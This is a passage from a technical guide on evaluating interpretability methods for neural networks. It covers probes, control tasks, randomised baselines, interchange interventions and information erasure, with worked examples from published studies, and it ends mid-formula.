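A good method should also turn down wrong suggestions. A tester can offer it variables that are absent from the algorithm and measure how many it rejects:

rejection rate = absent variables rejected / absent variables tested

In the network that computes (a² + b) mod 113, b² is a decoy, a variable the algorithm doesn't use. A method that rejects every variable also rejects every decoy, so the rejection rate for decoys means little without the share of real variables the method accepts. Random labels, which researchers use as decoys in control tasks for probes, test something different from b², which can be computed from a value the network does represent, b.

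A probe that reads b² correctly fails this test only if its user reports the result as evidence that the network computes b².

### Why randomised networks are needed as baselines

In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people in social situations to a dead salmon while scanning its brain. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results in which probes, attribution methods and circuit analysis all produced plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights.

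The proposed remedy is to run the whole method again on randomised copies of the network. The tester picks a score, such as probe accuracy or faithfulness, and counts how many of B randomised copies score at least as well as the trained network:

p = (1 + number of copies that match or beat the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just enough for the usual 5% threshold.

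Comparing a probe's accuracy with that of probes trained on randomly initialised networks can change the conclusion. In one experiment in the paper, linear probes used activations from the language model BERT to predict whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. A random network still gives each word its own vector, and enough of that information remains in later layers for a probe to learn which words go with positive reviews. Comparing the probe only with guessing therefore credits the network with information that was already in the input.

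Probes for parts of speech did better on the trained model than on the random copies, but only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, but the probes give no evidence that training put it there.

The right way to randomise a model depends on the question. To test whether the language model Pythia-160m builds up a representation of places' locations across its layers, researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude, and a probe on the last randomised layer still explained about 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers explained significantly more, so the trained layers had added to what the embeddings provided.

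Circuit methods need the same check. Conmy and colleagues shuffled a trained network's weights so it could no longer do its task, then used three methods to search it for a circuit that reproduced the original network's outputs. All three did worse than on the trained network, but two still made some progress, which suggests that they may also find spurious circuits in trained networks. Passing this check is not enough, however, because a trained network may represent a variable far better than a random one and never use it.

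### Agreement under intervention

Interchange interventions test use. If a method claims that component Π(V) holds variable V, the tester makes the same swap in the algorithm H and the network N and counts how often the outputs agree:

interchange intervention accuracy = share of pairs (b, s) for which swap(H, b, s, V) = swap(N, b, s, Π(V))

Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with the carried 1 in two-digit addition. The base is 17 + 25, which carries a 1, and the source is 30 + 47, which doesn't. Swapping in the source's carry should change the answer from 42 to 32.

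Only pairs with different carries test the claim, and including other pairs can inflate the score of a component that does nothing. With random digits, the units carry in 45 of 100 cases, so the base and source have the same carry about half the time. The correct output is then unchanged, so a component that does nothing passes. If the network adds correctly, such a component scores about 50%.

A high score also doesn't rule out other explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several algorithms could match the same network under intervention. A high score is more likely to mislead when the method can search for a complicated transformation of the activations before swapping them, because the transformation can supply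 structure that the network lacks.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Someone who understands an algorithm should be able to predict what it will do on unfamiliar inputs. But input-output examples also support predictions, so the measure of an explanation is what it adds:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy with examples alone

Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict when GPT-2 small would make errors. According to their account, the model picks the right name by detecting which one has already been repeated, so repeating both should cause errors. Before the clause in which John gives something to Mary, they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice. The model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the error rate was 0.4%,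 so length alone did not explain the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, so it is unclear how much the circuit helped.

Many networks with known algorithms always answer correctly, so anyone who knows the task can predict every output, and an explanation can't improve those predictions whether it is right or wrong. Networks that make systematic mistakes are better tests. An explanation of the single-circle Pizza network, for example, should let a tester predict that the network fails on numbers opposite each other on the circle. But a tester with enough queries could also learn this pattern from the outputs, which limits how much any explanation can add.

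### Stability across seeds and settings

If a method gives a different circuit each time it runs on the same network, at most one of its answers is exactly right. A common measure of agreement is the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number in either. Two sets of five edges with four in common score 4/6, or 0.67.

A method's settings can affect its results as much as chance does. ACDC did poorly on two Tracr networks when Conmy and colleagues replaced activations with values from other inputs, but it recovered both circuits perfectly when they replaced them with zeros.

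A method can also be stable for reasons unrelated to the network. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They compared the most important heads in an ordinary network with those in one where 75% of the weights had to be zero. The two lists overlapped heavily when a fixed rule chose among heads with equal scores. The overlap fell sharply when the choice was random, because the fixed rule had produced much of the agreement.

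Networks trained separately on the same addition task can end up with different internal representations, so differences in a method's results between them may be correct. A fair test of stability repeats the method on one network, or compares the method's results for each network with that network's own answer key.

### Cost and prior guesses

Circuit methods vary widely in how much computation they need. Testing every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, by intervention, takes 32,491 runs, one per edge. Edge attribution patching, which despite its name scores internal connections and not input features, uses gradients to estimate all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. On a network with a known circuit in *MIB*, the exact method had an area under the ROC curve of 0.28, worse than random scores at 0.44, while gradient-based estimates for edges reached 0.71 to 0.81. Mueller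 and colleagues ran the exact method on fewer examples because it was so slow, which may partly explain the result. It also tests edges one at a time, so it can miss the effect of removing several together.

A comparison should report how much computation each method takes alongside its accuracy, since random guessing takes almost none. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), for example, plots running time against the area under the ROC curve.

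A less visible drawback is how much of the answer the user has to guess beforehand. To train a probe, the user must name a variable and label examples with its value. An interchange intervention also requires an algorithm that predicts the result of each swap. Most circuit methods need pairs of inputs that differ only in what matters for the task. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) list 13 algorithms in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, and 11 of them require such pairs.

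A test that specifies the right variable in advance skips what may be the hardest part, deciding which variable to look for. A probe for cos(w(a + b)) would do well on the modular addition network, but few people would have thought to try that variable before researchers reverse-engineered the network. A stricter test would hide the true variable among plausible alternatives and record how many guesses the user needed.

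### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) combines several of these concerns in one criterion, that an explanation is good if it leads to a short proof that the network is accurate. Without any understanding of the network, the only way to prove this is to run it on every possible input. Knowing how the network works should let one argument cover many inputs.

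Each of 151 small transformers, with one attention head and no MLP, was trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their accuracy averaged 99.92%. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, so the largest gets most of the attention. The head then copies whatever it attends to.

Each proof is a calculation that gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy, or bound. For any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover, the calculation assumes the worst possible behaviour. A wrong explanation therefore cannot produce a false guarantee, only a weak one. Gross and colleagues score a proof by the number of operations it takes and by its tightness:

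tightness = guaranteed accuracy / actual accuracy

They tried 102 strategies, including these:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the network into separate paths | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use how attention grows with a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

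The second proof shows that the network must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences, which contain at most three different numbers. The third proof saves more work by treating all sufficiently small numbers together, because the head gives them so little attention weight.

The score needs both the tightness of the bound and the length of the proof, because checking every input gives a perfect bound without explaining anything, and a very short proof can guarantee almost nothing. Even together, these partly measure the skill of whoever writes the proof. For example, the last two rows of the table use the same understanding of the network, but one uses a better inequality, which doubles the guarantee.

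Correct explanations can also score badly. A single pattern, the size of the number, almost entirely describes one matrix that controls attention. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of its component matrices, the errors were small, but the proof had to assume that these errors combined in the worst way, which made the guarantee useless. In a deep network, such errors could accumulate over many layers. The criterion is most informative for small networks, where a tight, short proof is strong evidence that the explanation captures what matters for accuracy.

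### Which criteria suit which methods

A criterion is fair only if it tests the kind of claim that the method is used to make. Faithfulness, for instance, isn't a fair criterion for probes, because probes aren't used to identify circuits.

| Criterion | Probes | Attribution methods | Circuit analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, recall, area under the ROC curve | Fair for variables, not for edges | Fair for input features, not for edges | Fair |
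| Faithfulness, completeness, minimality | Not fair: no circuit proposed | Not fair: no circuit proposed | Fair |
| Rejection of absent variables | Fair only if the user claims that the network computes what the probe reads | Not fair: names no variables; irrelevant inputs can serve instead | Fair if the circuit assigns variables to its parts |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | Not fair to the probe alone; fair if it selects what to swap | Not fair: names no variables | Fair if the circuit assigns variables to its parts |
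| Gain in predicting new outputs | Not fair: does not say how the variable affects the output | Limited: scores explain one output at a time | Fair if the circuit comes with an algorithm |
| Comparison with randomised networks | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Stability | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Computing cost | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Prior guesses | Fair: variable and labels | Fair: often a comparison input | Fair: usually paired inputs, plus an algorithm to test roles |
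| Compact proof | Not fair: no account of the whole computation | Not fair: no account of the whole computation | Fair, but practical only for small networks |

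## Training a probe and checking what it learned by itself

A probe is also a trained model, so a high score may reflect what the network computed, what the probe learned by itself, or both. Training a probe takes minutes, and most of the effort goes into finding out which of these explains the score.

### The procedure

The researcher first picks a variable, such as a² in the network that computes (a² + b) mod 113, and then a layer and token position to look for it in. Knowing the network's algorithm narrows the choice. Researchers usually lack that guidance in a language model, and Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) warn in *Model Internals Speak Volumes* that a poor guess can make a variable look absent when it is somewhere else.

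The usual remedy is a sweep, with a separate probe for every layer and position, but the number of probes grows quickly. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) probes only one position, the equals sign in addition problems, but needed 720 probes to cover three digits, four layers, three kinds of probe, four ways of splitting numbers into tokens and five trained networks for each. The position can matter more than the layer. Dimofte and colleagues trained probes on language models navigating a grid, to predict the next move. In one model, GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy hardly changed between layers 11 and 20, but at every layer it was 12 to 16 percentage points higher at positions where a separate readout gave the most weight to direction words than at random positions.

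The researcher then divides the examples into three parts, using the training part to fit the probe's weights, the validation part to choose settings (including the layer and position, in a sweep), and the test part to measure the final score. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) describes a typical split, with 4,096 examples for training, 2,048 for validation and 2,048 for a single final test. If a researcher picks the best of 720 probes by test score, that score is partly due to luck. Activations from the same text should stay in the same part because they have so much in common. Dimofte and colleagues therefore kept each chain of reasoning whole when they split their data.

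For an activation vector h, a linear probe's scores are:

scores = Ah + c

The matrix A has one row per label, and c holds the constants. If the variable is a quantity, a single row w is enough, and the usual measure of success is R², the share of the variable's variance that the probe explains on held-out examples:

prediction = w · h + c

A nonlinear probe puts a hidden layer in between:

scores = A₂ ReLU(A₁h + c₁) + c₂

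### Why any function of a single token is decodable

On algorithmic tasks, even the linear probe is more powerful than it looks. Suppose a network has n tokens whose embeddings e₁, …, eₙ are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This is possible whenever the embeddings have at least n dimensions, as with 113 number tokens in a residual stream of 128 dimensions. Now give each token any label at all, and list the labels in a vector y. If E is the matrix whose rows are the embeddings, a probe with weights w assigns every token its label when

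Ew = y

Because the rows are independent, the matrix EEᵀ has an inverse, and one solution is

w = Eᵀ(EEᵀ)⁻¹y

Substituting it back gives EEᵀ(EEᵀ)⁻¹y = y. This holds for any labels, whether they mark the squares mod 113, mark the primes, or record the results of 113 coin tosses. For a probe with several classes, the same argument gives one row of weights per class, with a target of 1 for tokens in the class and 0 for the rest.

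A linear probe can therefore read a² perfectly from the embedding of a, before the first layer runs. Training the probe put the table of squares in w. The same is true later in the network as long as the residual stream carries the token's vector. An attention head that copies the vector to another position with a fixed weight only applies a linear map, which keeps the vectors independent unless it discards some directions.

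Trained networks do carry information about their inputs across layers and positions. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes identify tokens very accurately in the earliest layers and least accurately around the middle layers. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), which studies a polynomial task mod 50, a probe read the last input with a confidence of nearly 1 at that input's position and about 0.85 at the answer's position.

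Independent embeddings are sufficient for this but not necessary. In the modular addition networks, the circles supply x = cos(2πka/113), which is the same for a and 113 − a, just as their squares are. Each of the 57 squares therefore has its own cosine, and a linear probe can match them up by giving the label with cosine xⱼ the score

xⱼx − xⱼ²/2

which is highest for the label whose cosine is nearest to x. With precise enough activations, the probe would read a² from a network that only ever adds.

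Testing on held-out pairs does not expose the problem. If the researcher sets aside a fifth of the pairs (a, b), every value of a still appears in the training set with some other b, so the probe can learn the whole table. A stricter split sets aside every pair with a = 12. The label 31 still appears in training, because 101 has the same square, but a memorised table has no entry for 12. If the probe still outputs 31, the activations for 12 and 101 must have something in common, though as the circle shows, it need not be the square.

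Variables that depend on two tokens make better tests. If the residual stream holds a vector for a plus a vector for b, a linear regression probe can return only some function of a plus some function of b. It cannot return the cosine of a combined angle, which contains products of such functions. If the probe recovers that cosine, something nonlinear in the network must have combined the two inputs, although this may happen even in an untrained network.

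### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. They worked with ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence, and trained probes to predict parts of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can get these right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

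selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was 0.1 points better than the linear one at the real task but 21.6 points better at memorising arbitrary labels, so its small advantage is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer helped, but dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably help.

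Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), which complicates the comparison between layers. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify the word more easily from the first layer and use its identity as a shortcut to its part of speech.

In a small arithmetic network the control can be too severe. If the embeddings are independent, an unrestricted linear probe on them can get every random label right, so its selectivity for a² can't rise above zero even if the network computes squares further on. Zero selectivity therefore makes the accuracy uninformative, but doesn't show that the variable is missing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) similarly questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode the random labels, after its own probing method scored 74.48% on random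 tags although another test had suggested that the method learned little by itself. The lookup argument supports this objection, since an activation that identifies the token also determines any label attached to that token.

A control task has to match the shortcut the researcher is worried about. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control gives each position a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat the shuffled control, so they were using information besides position.

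### Counting the bits

Accuracy ignores how hard a probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort by imagining that Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In one version, she sends the first t₁ labels without any help, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next block, retraining as more labels arrive:

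total bits = t₁ log₂ K − sum over later blocks of log₂ p(block's labels | activations, earlier labels)

If a probe can find the pattern from a few examples, the later blocks are cheap.

Accuracy can misleadingly suggest that a model represents random tags better than real parts of speech. On ELMo's word vectors, before any context is added, a probe was 96.3% accurate for random tags and 93.7% for real parts of speech, but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. On the next layer, the random tags took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on the word vectors. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags took fewer bits in all ten.

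This measure needs care on arithmetic tasks, where memorising the labels takes few bits. A table that gives each of 113 numbers one of 57 labels takes only about 660 bits, however many examples use it. The total for a² is therefore hard to interpret without the total for random labels that also pair up the numbers. If the squares take clearly fewer bits than the random labels, the activations already group the numbers in a way that suits squaring.

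### Untrained networks, raw inputs and unseen combinations

A probe can do well even on a network with random weights, as the randomised copies of BERT showed. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) derived from older results that, with enough random features, a linear probe can read out almost any sufficiently smooth function of the input. They then simulated a network whose inputs depended on two hidden quantities. At a width of about 100 units, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly from an untrained network, just as it did from a trained one.

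When Kutluozen and colleagues reversed the regression and predicted the activations from the hidden quantities, they explained about 20% of the variance in wide untrained networks but 99% in a network trained with a penalty on large weights. This test shows whether a variable accounts for most of the variation in the activations, which is more than most claims about probes require. It would also give low scores to variables that a network represents faithfully along a curve, as the modular addition networks do with circles.

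*Represented Is Not Computed* combines several controls on one algorithmic task. Its transformers receive a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and return the digit at that position when N is written in base B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15. The textbook formula goes through Bᴰ and N/Bᴰ, and linear probes found both, along with the answer:

| Variable | Best probe's R² | R² from raw N, B and D | Largest share of the remaining gap closed by training |
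|---|---|---|---|
| Bᴰ | 1.00 | 0.25 | 98.0% |
| N/Bᴰ | 0.96 | 0.50 | 32.8% |
| Answer | 0.94 | 0.33 | 89.1% |

The third column comes from a linear regression on the three input numbers, without the network. It rules out that the variables merely rise and fall with the inputs. But this baseline is easy to beat, because the network receives tokens, each with its own vector. A fairer regression would give every token a separate coefficient, as a probe on the embeddings effectively does.

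The last column compares the networks with untrained copies. It gives the share of the gap between an untrained network's R² and a perfect 1 that training closed, at the best layer for the relevant token position. For N/Bᴰ, that share was only about a third. Someone who had only the raw-input regression for comparison would have credited training with the whole rise from 0.50 to 0.96.

All the activations came from combinations of N and B that were absent from the networks' training data, so the probes could not have been reading memorised answers to those questions. But each number and base did appear in the training data in other combinations, and holding out combinations does not stop a probe from learning a lookup table for single tokens.

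Correlated variables cause similar problems in language models. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts grammatical categories with 85% accuracy by recognising words, since many words nearly always belong to one category. The paper instead predicts the activations from both variables and checks whether leaving out the category makes the prediction worse. This test can't separate a from a² in the arithmetic network. If the regression has a coefficient for every value of a, adding a² can't improve it, because a determines a².

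### How powerful should a probe be?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the best probe they can train. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation R reduces uncertainty about the variable T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. Nobody can compute the last term directly, but a probe's cross-entropy, its average loss, is never smaller than H(T | R). Hence

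I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy of the probe

A better probe gives a more accurate estimate of the information in R, while a deliberately weak one underestimates it. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether a probe found the structure or learned the task, because saying that R contains the information means that the task can be learned from R.

Pimentel and colleagues also use this theory to prove that a representation cannot contain more information about a variable than the input does, because processing an input can lose information but never add any. If a is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 112, the uncertainty about a² mod 113 is about 5.83 bits. Knowing the token for a removes all of it. The embedding therefore already has the full 5.83 bits, and a layer that computed the square could not have more. A perfect probe would measure the same amount at every layer until the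 network discarded some of the information. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that perfect probes would teach researchers about language but nothing about the representation. They recommend instead studying how easily a probe can extract information, but they leave open how to define ease of extraction.

Researchers such as Alain and Bengio, and Hewitt and Liang, prefer simple probes so that they can attribute a probe's success to the representation rather than to the probe. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) reports on probing a forecasting network for quantities such as the volatility of its input. Probes with a hidden layer reached their ceiling at the embedding, because they could reconstruct the raw data and compute volatility themselves. Linear probes improved only after the network's own nonlinear layers. The network's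 final readout is also linear, so the linear probes measured whether the information was in a form the readout could use.

Researchers have not settled the dispute, and Dimofte and colleagues report results for both kinds of probe. But for known-algorithm networks, the argument for using the strongest probe is weak. Every intermediate variable is a function of the input, so a strong enough probe will recover it from any activations that preserve the input. A restricted probe can at least show that the network has made the variable easier to read, if the restriction suits how the network stores it.

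### When a probe is too simple

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, show how the wrong restriction can hide a variable. They gave the language model Gemma 2 2B additions such as 327 + 471 and probed every layer at the equals sign for the first digit of its answer. Of their 800 examples, 70% were for training and 30% for evaluation. They compared four probes:

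- a linear regression, w · h + c, rounded to the nearest digit
- a ten-way linear classifier with one set of weights per digit
- a circular probe, which projects h onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle
- a classifier with one hidden layer of 512 units

The circular probe learns two weight vectors, w₁ and w₂, and computes

digit = (10/2π) × atan2(w₁ · h, w₂ · h)

where atan2 gives the angle of the projected point. This probe and both classifiers reached about 92% in the last few layers. The linear regression did badly at every layer.

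Sun and colleagues' ten-way classifier and their regression are both linear, but the regression works only if the digits lie in order along one direction. In the deeper layers the digits form a rough circle, so no single direction puts all ten in order. The classifier can still read them because it needs only, for each digit, a direction in which that digit stands out from the others. With the regression alone, Sun and colleagues might have wrongly concluded that the digit wasn't there, or that no linear probe could read it.

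The probes could also read the correct first digit with more than 90% accuracy, even though the model had got many of the examples wrong. The probes may therefore have been doing the addition themselves. To check, Sun and colleagues probed layer 5 for the digits of the two numbers being added, and recovered them with 88% to 100% accuracy. But probes at that layer could not predict the sum well, so having the two numbers available was not enough for a probe to add them. The check isn't conclusive, because 560 training examples may be enough for a probe to learn addition from the way one layer represents the numbers, but too few for another layer. Sun and colleagues think the probes were probably refining a noisy, partial result that the model had already produced.

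A badly chosen variable can have the same effect as a badly chosen probe. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes could tell black pieces from white with only 62% to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear representation of the board. When researchers relabelled the pieces by whether they belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%.

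### Where decodability is enough

A probe that passes the relevant controls shows that training made the variable easier for that kind of probe to read at a particular layer and position than it would be from the inputs or from a network with random weights. Only interventions can show that the network uses the variable, but some purposes don't require that evidence. Shen and colleagues identified speakers from a speech model's activations with 94.5% accuracy, which is a privacy concern whether or not the model uses speaker identity. The strongest probe is the right one for assessing that risk because an eavesdropper would use it.

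Detecting errors is another such purpose. Sun and colleagues trained one probe to predict the model's digit and another to predict the correct digit, and flagged an error whenever the two disagreed. They also trained single probes to predict errors directly. Most of the detectors exceeded 90% accuracy, and some approached 95%. Without further training, they were about 85% accurate on the intermediate steps of word problems. When the researchers asked the model to redo the steps flagged by the best detector, the model corrected up to 11.8% of the real errors. With most wordings of the request, it left all the wrongly flagged steps correct.

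A monitor needs different checks from a claim about computation, because it has to work at the error rates and on the kinds of text found in use. The detectors' accuracy was measured on data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but Gemma made mistakes in only about 1% of three-digit additions. If a detector were right 95% of the time on both kinds of answer, then in 10,000 ordinary additions it would catch about 99 of 104 errors and raise about 495 false alarms, so only about one flag in six would mark a real error. Accuracy also depended on how the model laid out its work, and the best detector was only 72% accurate when the model wrote its reasoning freely instead of as neat equations.

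## Testing whether the network uses what a probe finds

An accurate probe shows that an intermediate variable can be decoded from a network's activations, but not that the network computes the variable or uses it to reach its answer. To test those claims, a researcher has to change the activations and measure the effect on the output, though these interventions can also give misleading results.

### Why decodable information may go unused

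Networks carry a lot of information that their task doesn't require. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "is there a blue sphere?" Linear probes on the residual stream recovered almost every property of the scene, including the colours of background objects that the question didn't mention. Even the scores of the most likely output tokens revealed properties such as the sphere's size and material. The architecture makes this more likely, because whatever a layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

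A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with the variable. For instance, a word's position in a sentence is correlated with its grammatical role, so a direction that predicts the role may instead encode the position. A variable can also be present without the rest of the network using it. In the three-neuron network that Geiger and colleagues built, for example, the sum i + j had an output weight of zero.

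Another tempting argument starts from cases where the probe is right and the network is wrong. It concludes that the network had the answer and lost it on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a counterexample. Let z be 0 or 1, let the last activation be z itself, and let the network score its two possible answers as follows:

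score for 0 = 0,  score for 1 = z − 2

The network always answers 0, because the second score is −2 or −1. A probe on the activation is right every time the network is wrong, but the network still keeps the information about z, which can be read just as well from the second score.

They also tested the argument on the language model Pythia-1.4B, which had to recall the task a list assigned to a given name. They trained one decoder on the last activation and another on the model's scores for the candidate answers. On 193 of the fully trained model's errors, the activation decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the score decoder 18.1%, so they found no sign that the scores had lost the information. With only 20 training examples per answer, the comparison could have missed a modest loss.

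### A network that represents the textbook steps but does not pass them on

*Represented Is Not Computed*, by Darade and Thorat, follows the base-digit task from probes to interventions. The network must return digit D of N in base B, counting from 0 on the right:

answer = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, N/Bᴰ is 255/16, or about 15.94, which rounds down to 15, and 15 mod 16 is 15. Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer networks from different random starting weights. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B absent from training.

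The best probes had R² values of 0.94 to 1.00, and their results fit the textbook method well. They decoded Bᴰ at D's position at layer 0, N/Bᴰ at the same position at layer 2, and the answer at an output position at layer 9. The network seemed to compute N/Bᴰ at D's position and send it to the output. Some of these quantities were nearly as decodable before training, which weakens the case for this explanation but doesn't refute it, because a trained network can use information that was available from the start.

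Darade and Thorat then stopped the output positions from attending to D's position in selected layers, leaving all other attention unchanged:

| Layers with attention to D blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| 0–9 (all) | 32.06% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |

The output depends mostly on what the output positions read from D's position in the early layers, especially layer 1. The probes for N/Bᴰ did best slightly later, but they already did well in those early layers, so the ablations cannot show which quantity the output positions read.

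To find out, Darade and Thorat used a form of interchange intervention. An attention head takes a key and a value from each position. The key determines how much weight the position gets, and the value is the content the head copies. They replaced the keys and values that the output positions received from D's position with those from a second input, the donor. Everything else, including D's own residual stream, still came from the base input.

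Suppose the base is (255, 16, 1), with the answer 15, and the donor is (100, 16, 1), for which N/Bᴰ is 6.25 and the answer is 6. If the output positions read N/Bᴰ from D's position, the swap should move the answer from 15 towards 6. If they read only D, nothing should change, because both inputs have the same D. But a donor with D = 2 should change the answer to 0, since 255/256 is less than 1. Across the test inputs, only changes in D carried over:

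| Donor differs from the base in | Network gives the base's answer | Network gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

These swaps covered all ten layers. When Darade and Thorat swapped only layer 1, using donors with a different D, the three networks gave the donor's answer 67.63% of the time on average, ranging from 42.72% to 81.13%.

N and B could still have been combined somewhere else before reaching the output. Darade and Thorat therefore searched backwards from the output positions for attention connections whose removal lowered accuracy, and then blocked all the others. The remaining connections, about a fifth of the candidates, were enough for 93.40% accuracy. They carried N, B and D to the output positions by mostly separate routes. Of the 18 routes found across the three networks, 17 appeared in all three.

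Darade and Thorat limit their conclusion to the route from D's position to the output. The output positions receive all three inputs and might compute N/Bᴰ from them, so Darade and Thorat do not claim that the network never computes it. Their search also does not prove that the circuit is the only one or the smallest.

The training data may also have favoured this result. Each example appeared with N, B and D in all six orders, and a position in this kind of transformer can use information only from earlier positions. D came after both N and B in only two of the six orders, so a network that relied on finding N/Bᴰ at D's position would have failed on the other four. A network trained only on the order N, B, D might well have relied on that position.

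### Erasing the information

One way to test use is to remove the variable from the activations and see whether the network gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, train a linear probe for the variable and delete the part of each activation h that lies along the probe's direction w:

h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w

This probe can no longer recover the variable, but a new one may still find it along another direction. The procedure therefore repeats the two steps until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Each round deletes several directions if the variable has many labels. After the last round, the rest of the network runs on the edited activations.

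Deleting any directions may harm performance, so the researchers delete the same number of random directions as a control. In another control, they give the deleted labels back to the network and retrain its last step. If performance recovers, the loss of the labelled variable is enough to explain the damage.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT, which predicted words correctly about 94% of the time before any deletion:

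| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.34% | 31.76% | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Named entities | 93.53% | 86.09% | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12% | 59.25% | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| End of a phrase | 83.09% | 58.51% | 22 | 94.32% | 93.86% |
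| Grammatical relation | 76.00% | 11.44% | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% |

Probes could detect where phrases begin and end, but deleting this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from deletion. The result for phrases applies only to the last layer, and BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers. The result also depends on the task. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as in its training, deleting the boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than random deletion did.

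The last row of the table shows the method's main weakness. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and after losing 738 of them the network can hardly predict words whichever ones they are. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a more precise way to erase a variable, based on a theorem about averages: no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average activation. It is therefore enough to make the averages equal, and LEACE does this with the smallest possible change to the activations. For a variable with two values, the formula reduces to:

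h′ = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

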